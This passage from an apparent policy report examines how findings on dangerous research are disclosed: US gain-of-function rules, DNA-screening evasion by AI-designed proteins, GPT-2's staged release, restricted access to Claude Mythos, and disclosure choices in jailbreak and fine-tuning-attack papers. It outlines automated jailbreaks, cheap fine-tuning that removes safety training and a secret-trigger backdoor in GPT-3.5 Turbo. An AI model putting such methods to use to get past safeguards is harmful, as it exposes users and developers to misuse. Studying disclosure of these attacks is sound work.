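| 2026 policy | The institution's committee, then a single national body | Before funding, with yearly checks by the institution | It can put information controls in the grant terms; journals receive only advice |

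The government issued the 2012 policy on 29 March, the day the board began its second meeting on the ferret papers. It covered "dual-use research of concern", the small part of dual-use biology that someone could most directly misuse. The policy defined this research by a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. In autumn 2014, *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (Federal Register, 2014) announced a companion policy that required universities and other institutions to set up their own review committees.

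The government also paused funding that autumn for some gain-of-function research on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability. The 2017 framework let this funding resume if a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services first weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous projects. Critics have long said that these measures failed to restrict the worst experiments, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025).

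In May 2024 the White House science office merged the earlier rules into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. The University of Maine told its staff that NIH had cut off funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign groups in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and had suspended other funding for such research. The replacement policy came more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

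### The policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces all four earlier policies. It drops the list of pathogens and uses criteria based on what an experiment could lead to. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined by seven outcomes that make a biological agent more dangerous, combined with the possibility of serious harm to society. That harm can include an information hazard. Work that could have such an outcome may be funded only after review to ensure that it stays outside the forbidden category.

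A university virologist applying for a grant must first declare in writing whether the project falls under the policy. If it might, the virologist and a university committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the project, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. Both documents go to a new, independent, government-wide review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The agency then decides. To discourage false declarations, the body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not covered. A researcher whose project unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failing to do so can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal life-science funding.

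The policy suggests, but does not require, that journals consider a review procedure for potentially dangerous manuscripts, and it says editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. The government has more control over the researchers it funds. Their risk plan becomes a condition of the grant, and it can require them to alert a journal before submitting a paper and to control how they share information. Purely computational work is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

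Privately funded laboratories at institutions that receive no federal money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow the same procedures. The government says that stopping all such research would require new legislation. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to create an independent review board or restrict funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

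Microbiologists have objected to how much the new policy covers. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the professional society ASM warns that broad definitions could stop research the country needs for future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would rather see money spent on safer facilities and better training. Dropping the list closes a gap, since a new pathogen could be dangerous without being on it, but it also relies more on the judgement of researchers who want the grant.

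As of December 2026, the system is only partly in place. The review body was due by 18 October and guidance for institutions by 17 November, and universities have until mid-January to set up their committees. The suspension under the 2025 order continues until agencies have issued their rules and the reviews are working. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, keeps flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements, which it does not appear to have done yet.

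### How often journals step in

Journals have always been able to refuse a paper on security grounds. In 2003 a group of leading editors agreed that they would sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefit. They seem to have done so rarely. The American Society for Microbiology's journals received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002, gave roughly 300 an extra security check, and sent only two of those to the full publications board. In its first well-known case, in 2005, the NSABB supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus.

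One exception was a 2013 report in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* on an apparently new botulinum toxin. The authors withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because no antidote was known. The sequence became public after further tests found that an existing antitoxin worked. The bird flu board had no comparable event to wait for.

These cases are old and few, and publishers do not routinely report how many papers they change or refuse. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* examines why so few studies have been flagged. Dangerous results may be uncommon, but editors may also fail to recognise them, and some authors probably remove sensitive details before submitting, which no journal would count. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the checks work. Machine-learning conferences later introduced their own ethics review, and like journals they have to judge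 finished work.

### A patch and a locked archive in 2025

The bird flu board had wanted to publish the findings and give the details only to selected scientists. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper on those terms, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied the software that is meant to stop customers from ordering genes for dangerous proteins from companies that make DNA to order. They found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some of the software missed. They worked only on computers, so they estimated which versions would still be harmful but did not test them.

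The project began with preparations for a workshop in October 2023. In an early trial, the researchers sent altered sequences to four synthesis companies, and almost all of them got through screening, according to The Tech (2025). Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House National Security Council, brought the draft paper to the workshop and advised against distributing it.

The team took that advice, then followed a practice from computer security. For ten months it worked confidentially with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop better screening and distribute the updates. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, writes in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that the group delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the protection. It did not set a 90-day deadline like Google's. A deadline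 would have been less useful here because the companies that had to act were already taking part.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the study's preprint, that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the altered proteins judged most likely to keep their harmful function. About 3% still got through, and because these figures are averages, an individual tool may have missed more. The updates also protect only against orders placed with companies that screen. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expected it to be harder to recognise dangerous proteins that do not yet exist, since current software looks for known ones.

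The public paper describes the weakness and the results. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit independent of the journal and the government, holds the sensitive data and code. Researchers can apply for access by stating who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy.

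The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the programme running. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Horvitz believes the arrangement is the first in which a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

Most of what the bird flu board lacked in 2012 was therefore in place before *Science* published anything. The researchers had time to arrange it because they began two years before publication, while the board saw its manuscripts only after the journals had received them. Their problem was also easier, because a limited number of companies could install a software update, whereas no one could patch the human immune system against a new flu. The original team was also willing to withhold its own material, so nobody had to force it to.

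Gated access still disadvantages outsiders. A scientist who doubts the results has to persuade a committee before downloading the code to check them. That should be easy for a professor at a well-known university, but it may be much harder for the kind of unknown researcher Racaniello had in mind, who has a good idea but no reputation.

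## GPT-2 and the staged release of models

AI researchers first argued publicly about withholding work in February 2019, over GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, described the model in a paper but kept back the largest version, which it released nine months later. By then outsiders had rebuilt the model, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Companies have since used staged release for far more capable models. Staged release works less well for attacks on safety training, because a reader can often copy an attack from its description.

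### Four versions in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, so the model had no safety training to undo, and any danger lay in its ordinary output. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), warned that people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI therefore released a version about a twelfth of the full size, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

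OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It said that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated how to publish dangerous findings, and that AI researchers would eventually need to do the same. It knew that some other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped that only a few would do so at first, which would leave time to discuss the consequences.

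The February post promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The plan to release larger versions in turn came in May.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes and a first analysis of how to detect it |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release and a model contract for sharing with partners |
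| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would publish something similar, and whether there were signs of misuse. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would achieve little.

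OpenAI also gave selected partners early access to the larger versions. By August it was working with four research institutions. Cornell University studied whether GPT-2's text persuaded people, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in it, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further.

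### What OpenAI found between releases

In one Cornell test, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and the result made OpenAI more cautious. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, which raised the model's score slightly. OpenAI explained that this imitated a real disinformation campaign, in which someone would presumably also discard the worst drafts.

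In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. They gave 6.07 to the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 to the 774-million version and 6.91 to the full model. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. This showed that extremists could use the model this way, but not that any had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

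OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, but the company thought a detector used on its own would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. If a social network has a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag 990. OpenAI published its detector to help researchers, while acknowledging that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

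OpenAI also looked for real misuse and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written the code or instructions to do it. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model and its code on 5 November.

The lack of observed misuse is only moderately reassuring, because people who download a model can run it privately. OpenAI had to rely on public evidence and reports from others, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Between stages, OpenAI could learn more about the quality of GPT-2's text than about who was using the model.

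### Two students rebuild the model

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and several laboratories had also chosen to withhold their own large models. Connor Leahy, an independent replicator, decided not to release his model either. Leahy's *Addendum* later conceded that the model was not identical to OpenAI's and that some of the tests of its quality were flawed.

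Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then released their own version of GPT-2. They had no earlier experience with language models, but they adapted code from a similar system and collected their own web pages to train on. Their model performed about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tested. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They argued that delaying release works only if a model is hard to reproduce, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

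They had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and failed. OpenAI also had trouble talking to other laboratories, because it often didn't know whom to contact and the conversations touched on confidential systems. Software researchers could at least pass messages through CERT/CC.

The students' model was public for at least two months before OpenAI released the full version. OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse therefore covers a period when anyone could already download a similar model.

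### Was it worth withholding?

Critics accused OpenAI of hype. Withholding the model made it famous, and newspapers described it as too dangerous to release. University researchers also complained that unless OpenAI chose them as partners, they could not get the weights they needed to check its results or look for the model's faults. The evidence of danger was weak. The February post listed ways to misuse GPT-2 but included no experiment to measure whether using the model for any of them would be cheaper or more effective than hiring people to write.

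The day after the announcement, the teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). It presented a case for release because that side had received little careful attention, but its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI had been wrong. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

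OpenAI replied that it wanted to practise caution before it was needed. Other groups released larger models in the autumn, after which withholding GPT-2 protected almost nobody. OpenAI still completed the staged release as scheduled so that later developers would have one complete example to study.

That is a better defence of the release than any claim about GPT-2's dangers. But practising on a fairly harmless model also had a drawback, since people who have heard one false alarm may ignore the next. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later had doubts about this kind of reasoning. In remarks quoted by Willison (2024), he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and against giving governments powers that they would be slow to give back. He still supported the announcement's call for governments to monitor AI more systematically.

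### Publication norms and hosted access

The argument over GPT-2 led to attempts to write general rules. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, co-hosted a dinner with OpenAI in 2019 to discuss publication norms and started a research project on them. The Partnership found little agreement. Some researchers thought considering the consequences of their work was not part of their job, and others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

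The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (May 2021) made six recommendations, citing GPT-2 and the impact statements required by the NeurIPS conference as early trials. It recommended that authors report their contribution, its likely consequences and the computing power they used, and routinely discuss possible harms with colleagues. It also recommended that research leaders review risks while a project could still change, and commend people who pointed them out. Conferences and journals were to check whether authors had considered the consequences, and set up a separate review for papers that might be too dangerous to publish.

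Reporting computing power is useful because it indicates how much an imitator would have to spend, as the students' $50,000 did for GPT-2. The Partnership also asked authors to focus on what their paper made newly possible, so that a paper reporting a small improvement would not need a long discussion of AI's dangers. These recommendations were voluntary, and much AI research appears online before reviewers read it.

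In June 2020 OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API). Customers could send the model text but could not download it, so OpenAI could watch for misuse and block customers, which it could not do with GPT-2. OpenAI could also charge for each request, which gave it a commercial reason to restrict access as well as a safety reason.

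This control lasts only as long as the weights stay private. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, before a planned release of the weights. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days. Solaiman thought serious research on a model's social effects usually takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

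Hosted access also lets the developer choose who may examine a model. Outside researchers might hesitate to publish an unflattering result if they could lose access for it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the early testers instead.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Three people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Clark, had since co-founded the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws without human help, which attackers could also have used. Anthropic said that its safety policy did not require the restriction.

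The first users were roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, which Nolan (2026) described as a group of big technology and cybersecurity firms. They maintained important software, and their terms of access allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

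The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards on dangerous topics, and gave vetted defenders a version with some of those safeguards lifted (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly.

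Anthropic still limits who can use the less restricted version. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) records that it reorganised access for security teams into three tiers in October. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is available only to vetted organisations, which now include life scientists as well as cyberdefenders. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

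*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the announcement to OpenAI's early practice of promoting a model's dangers while withholding it, but acknowledged that the caution might be justified. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was more sympathetic, accepting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare.

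Anthropic had much stronger grounds for restricting access than OpenAI had in 2019. It could point to real flaws in widely used software, and each flaw its partners fixed before the public release left one fewer for attackers to find. There was nothing comparable to fix during GPT-2's nine-month staged release. However, the old complaint about outsiders still applies, because Anthropic chose the partners, and a small security team without an invitation could not use the model or check the claims about it.

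### Why an attack method is harder to stage

A developer can explain a good deal about a model and still keep control of it for a while, because anyone who wants a copy has to build it. After OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 in February, an imitator still had to collect the data, write or adapt the code, and obtain $50,000 worth of computing. Copying a model like Mythos Preview would cost far more.

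By contrast, a reader can try a jailbreak the same day they read a paper explaining how to write it. Fine-tuning attacks take more work, but often far less than training a model from scratch.

Most attacks have no smaller, safer version to release first. The smallest GPT-2 wrote worse text than the largest, so OpenAI could study a weaker product before releasing a stronger one. A team that demonstrates an attack on a small model may already have explained how to attack a large one. The team can release the details in stages, but each extra detail narrows an attacker's search.

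Between stages, the developer of a hosted model can also search its records for attempts to use the attack. OpenAI could not monitor the use of GPT-2 this way. Nobody can count the people trying an attack on an open-weight model, so a researcher who waits six months for signs of misuse may learn very little.

Altered weights are an exception because they are a model. A team can host them on its own server, give access to a few vetted researchers and monitor the researchers' use of them. The team gains little from this if the accompanying paper includes instructions for making similar weights.

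A published jailbreak can also undermine a staged release. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered Mythos-class models with safeguards to the public and versions with fewer safeguards to vetted organisations. A jailbreak that bypasses the public models' safeguards gives everyone some of the abilities reserved for vetted users, at least until Anthropic blocks it.

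## Prompt attacks on hosted models and what their authors released

In July 2023 a group of researchers gave three companies a few days' notice of a new kind of jailbreak and then published nearly everything about it, including the code. Other researchers adopted the attack as a standard test for new defences. People who published jailbreaks in 2026 made very different choices about what to release. But they often defended those choices with arguments the 2023 team had used, for which the evidence is uneven.

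### A few days' notice in July 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the writing of jailbreaks. Until then, people had mostly written them by hand, which took effort, and companies could often block each one. The paper's method generated text that made a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. Text that worked on open-weight models sometimes worked on hosted ones too, though less often on OpenAI's GPT-4 than on the older GPT-3.5, and very rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2.

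The paper appeared on Thursday 27 July. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the team had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. That is much less notice than the 90 days Project Zero gives software vendors. Google may have known sooner, since two of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind.

However, a longer embargo would have had no obvious end, because the companies could block particular strings of text but nobody knew how to stop the method from producing new ones. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on the team, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution". Researchers had failed for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems. Three months might still have let the companies make the attack harder, though not impossible.

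On their project page, Zou and colleagues wrote that they were disclosing the research "in full", including the code. However, they withheld some of the strings, left full prompts out of the paper, and chose examples for the website that they judged relatively harmless.

They published mainly because they thought any dedicated team would eventually find the techniques, which were simple and resembled earlier published work. Hand-written jailbreaks were also already circulating widely, so they judged the extra harm to be small "for the time being". They expected the danger to grow as people let language models act on their own, and wanted developers to understand the weakness before then.

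Anthropic's Michael Sellitto responded that the company was researching ways to block such attacks and had more work to do. OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks, and Google said it would keep improving the guardrails in Bard, its chatbot at the time. In the statements Metz quoted, no company offered a fix or a date for one.

More than four months later, the attack still worked on GPT-3.5. Kolter (2023) demonstrated it live in a talk on 9 December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and succeeded on the first try, having warned the audience that it worked about half the time. Over the same months, Claude had become much more robust, although the team could still break it with a little manual work. By April 2026, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), the latest models had better defences against the strings that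 the method produces.

### How the attack became a standard test

In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, an article for their company Gray Swan, Zou, Wang and colleagues count more than 400 citations of the paper in under a year and credit it with starting a "gold rush" of research on jailbreaks and defences. They have an interest in saying so, but other researchers' work supports the claim that the attack was widely used.

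The public benchmark *JailbreakBench* (2024) went further than the original team by including a collection of jailbreak prompts, some of which contain strings made with the 2023 method. The paper notes that researchers had hesitated to share such material because people might misuse it, but says developers could use it to train models to resist attacks. Holding back some of the strings in July 2023 therefore delayed the release of this kind of material by less than a year.

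Researchers still use the attack. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) includes it, with its default settings, in a worst-case test of a new defence. Few attacks stay in use for three years, since models change every few months, and public code is probably a large part of why this one has.

### Five disclosure statements from 2026

Five attack papers from 2026 illustrate how differently researchers now handle disclosure. Only a survey of the whole literature could show how common each choice is.

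*ADVERSA*, by one researcher without institutional funding, tested models from three companies in 15 conversations and produced four jailbreaks. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested ten OpenAI models for the company Adversa AI. Their jailbreak raised GPT-5.4's rate of harmful answers from zero to 24% on a standard set of harmful requests. In a wider test, however, it never worked on six of the ten models.

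*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) presents a system whose jailbreaks can bypass several kinds of defence. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that obtained prohibited answers from hosted models. *REPRO* (2026) describes an automated jailbreak search that, by its own scoring, succeeded on every test request against all 36 models tried.

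| Paper | Notice to companies | Published | Withheld | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADVERSA* | None | Testing framework and the general categories of prompt that worked | Exact prompts and the details of two test goals | The weakness was already public, and exact prompts could help attackers without helping research much |
| Polyakov and Kuznetsov | OpenAI, before publication | Method and example prompts | Parts of the models' answers, available on request | Others can check the result, and secrecy would bring limited benefit |
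| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, on 21 January | Code and prompt templates with the harmful requests removed | Models' raw answers, encrypted for reviewers | Defenders need to understand which patterns get past their filters |
| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Description of the method | Code, until fixes make it useless | The code would help people obtain prohibited answers |
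| *REPRO* | None, but companies can ask for details | Code, attack strategies and starting prompts | Full collection of successful attacks | The test requests and strategies were already public |

The papers contain little about how the companies replied. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* gives the clearest account. An Anthropic researcher assured its authors that the responsible teams had received their report. Anthropic then released Fable 5 on 9 June with the change they had recommended as the easiest way to stop the attack. The authors would like to believe that their report contributed, but they acknowledge that developers were already moving in that direction. They also noticed that by 5 June one of Google's models had begun giving shorter, less detailed answers to the attack. Neither change shows that the reports had any effect.

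The researchers also disagree about which part of a finding is dangerous. Polyakov and Kuznetsov print example prompts but cut the answers, while *ADVERSA* omits the prompts. Cutting the answers keeps harmful text out of the paper, but anyone with a working prompt can get a similar answer until the developer blocks that prompt. Removing the harmful request from a template has a similar limitation, because an attacker already knows what to ask for and can add it back.

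A sixth paper, *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), follows the software model more closely. It describes an attack on AI agents. Before releasing any materials, its authors notified the provider of every model they had tested, as well as the makers of four browser agents and two detection products. Each notice included a defence and began a 90-day embargo on the full attack materials, with extensions for companies still working on a fix. After the embargo, other researchers will have to request the materials and accept terms of use. The paper gives the defence in full, so defenders can use it during the embargo.

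### "Attackers would find it anyway"

Zou and colleagues had some evidence for this argument in 2023, since their method made only small changes to published techniques. But they also asked why nobody had already built such an attack. They suspected that earlier researchers had concentrated on easier problems, and that language models had only recently become powerful enough to be worth attacking this way. Others would probably have found the method eventually, because its ingredients were public. However, those ingredients had been public for some time before anyone combined them successfully, so attackers may not have found the method within an ordinary three-month embargo.

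Polyakov and Kuznetsov provide better evidence, though they present it for another purpose. They describe a similar jailbreak that Guo and colleagues published in 2025 as concurrent work, so two teams had developed closely related attacks at around the same time. The attacks were not identical, because an attacker using the earlier version could not choose which harmful request the model answered.

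Researchers have a reason to emphasise such differences, since they need to persuade reviewers that their work is new. They then have to argue that an attack original enough to publish is also obvious enough that publishing it reveals little. Both can be true if several groups are close to the same discovery, but a list of earlier papers does not show how close they are.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) gives a weaker argument for release. Its authors released an attack framework partly because anyone who could "read this paper" and run a small model could already do the same things. This is circular, since they were deciding whether to give people the paper and framework at all. They considered vetting users or releasing the framework in stages, but rejected both with some reservations. They withheld the text of answers they had verified as harmful, though other researchers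 can request it.

Even when others are certain to rediscover a jailbreak, a delay of a few months can give the company hosting the model time to block it, making the attack less useful to anyone who finds it later. None of the five papers estimates how long rediscovery would take.

### "The companies already know"

*ADVERSA* and *REPRO* both justify giving no notice by saying that their kinds of attack were already public. *REPRO* adds that its test requests came from public benchmarks, which the companies' models face continually.

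This shows that the companies knew about the kind of attack, but not that they knew which prompts worked on their current models, the detail that helps most with a repair. The high success rates in *REPRO* also suggest that the companies did not yet have an adequate defence, whatever they knew.

*REPRO* reports drawing its attack strategies from published work, but its system also creates new ones while it runs, which a company could not have read about in advance. The authors offer to send their successful attacks to any affected company that asks, and intend to give notice in future when they find previously unreported kinds of attack. For now, a company has to notice the paper and contact them.

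Sending a short report takes far less work than running the experiments, so uncertainty about what a company knows seems a poor reason to skip it. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), for example, withholds its full collection of successful prompt templates from the public but shares it with the affected model providers.

Maple and colleagues recommend describing the general failure and the affected safety property to developers, but keeping the exact test prompts private. This protects a benchmark from developers who would train on its prompts. A researcher who has found one dangerous jailbreak usually has no benchmark to protect, and so can send developers the prompt.

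### "Defenders need the code"

This justification has the best historical support, because defenders did use the 2023 attack for years. Publication may also have helped companies strengthen their models. Polyakov and Kuznetsov found that an older published style of attack, related to theirs, failed completely on GPT-5.4. The developers may have learned from the published work or from their own testing, and this result doesn't show which.

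Still, defenders may learn little from public code. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for the 2023 attack on a single model, Llama-2-7B. They range from 88% in the original paper to 23.7% in a later one, probably because the method involves a lot of chance. A defence that appears to halve the success rate may only have been tested against a weak run of the attack.

Defenders also tend to test new systems with old attacks that those systems can already stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that they commonly use fixed sets of known prompts that worked on an earlier model. The paper instead adapted its attacks to each defence and broke 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially.

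The case of a defence called JBShield shows why the code for an adapted attack matters. Its creators reported that no adapted version of the 2023 attack got through, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that they described this test only briefly and published no code for it. In the later paper's tests, the standard attack also failed, but an attack designed for JBShield got past it. The original test code would have let the later team check much sooner whether the reported result came from a strong defence or a weak test.

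Code is more useful to defenders than a list of prompts because they can adapt it to their own systems, but this does not mean everyone should have it. Maple and colleagues would put automation code under the same gated access as their prompts. They also suggest timestamped submissions, so that researchers can prove when they made a discovery without publishing the attack.

Nobody knows how well that arrangement would have worked for the 2023 attack. It would probably have reduced misuse, but also the number of small university groups testing new defences, since they would have had to apply for access. None of the five 2026 papers compares what defenders achieve with and without the code, so the question remains open.

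### "Anyone could regenerate the prompts"

*REPRO* withholds its collection of successful attacks but tells readers that they can generate their own with the released code. The paper presents this as a benefit to companies that want to test their systems. Because readers can generate their own attacks, withholding the collection provides limited protection.

The authors have substantial evidence that regeneration is possible. In the runs they recorded in detail, half of the test requests took 24 attempts or fewer. The system runs on a consumer graphics card, and they say engineers without special training in attacking AI models can operate it.

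Outsiders should expect somewhat weaker results than these, for two reasons. First, in most runs the system started with attacks that had already worked on earlier requests, and the authors now withhold the full collection of these attacks. They tested the system from scratch only in a smaller experiment. Second, the same model guided the search and judged whether each answer was a success, so any mistake in the attack's favour inflated the score. This effect may be small, because two other models rechecked 365 answers and were usually more lenient when they disagreed with the original judgement.

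*ADVERSA* withholds its prompts more effectively, partly because its results are harder to repeat. The author tried each combination of goal and model only once and had four successes in total. Someone who runs the released framework may get different prompts or none that work. This makes the release less useful to attackers, but a sceptical researcher has to ask the author for the original prompts to check those four results.

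*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* describes its method, but its authors plan to keep the code private until it no longer works. A capable programmer could probably rebuild the code from the description, so withholding it mainly delays people who only know how to run a finished program.

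## Retraining and data-poisoning attacks

A company can often block a jailbreak on its own servers, but nobody can restore the safety training of a model that someone has downloaded and retrained. Researchers who find a retraining attack therefore have no fix to wait for, and most have published their findings. They mainly argue that developers and governments should not count on safety training to make an open-weight model safe. That argument has held up well, but it is a much weaker reason to release code, harmful training data or altered models. By 2026, thousands of models without working safety training were available online.

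### Three teams in one month

In the summer of 2023, Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, and OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on its servers. That October, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that a little further training removed most of the safety training from both models. The cheapest version of the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. With a stronger version, the share of harmful requests that received answers graded most harmful rose from 1.8% to 91.8%.

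The researchers told OpenAI before publishing. They released their training code, which they thought would make little difference since ordinary fine-tuning already did the damage. They withheld the harmful questions and answers, partly because some answers contained what might be real links to malicious websites. They repeated the tests on a public set of requests that would be less useful to a criminal, so that others could check the result. They also accepted that OpenAI might improve its service in response, which would make their experiments impossible to repeat.

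Later the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported removing the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests. The altered model refused five and did about as well as the original on two tests of general ability. The researchers worried that people might misuse their model or copy their work, so they withheld the altered weights, the dataset and the exact methods. Their disclosure statement does not mention telling Meta, which could not have repaired copies that people had already downloaded.

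This withholding may not have achieved much. The paper's title names the general technique, and Qi and colleagues released code for retraining the smallest Llama 2 chat model at about the same time. A third team, led by Xianjun Yang, also published that October. Its method needed about an hour of computing on a consumer graphics card, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Three teams publishing in one month is better evidence than researchers usually have when they say that attackers would find a method anyway. Withholding the weights still had some value, because it denied people a large, ready-made model.

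### What a fine-tuning service can change

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can reject harmful training data, mix in safety examples, test the finished model and refuse to deploy it. Someone retraining a downloaded copy can skip these safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggested that the licence for an open-weight model could require a safety test before anyone released a retrained version, but expected this to be hard to enforce against adversaries.

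Even a hosted service can't rely fully on these checks. Qi and colleagues got past the likely screening of training data with material that contained nothing openly harmful. They also trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful grade of answer to 63.3% of test requests with the phrase but only 4.2% without it, so it might have passed a routine test.

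Companies did get better at blocking fine-tuning attacks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) found that the attacks of 2023 no longer worked on the services tested. The early warning to OpenAI may have helped, but so may the research published afterwards.

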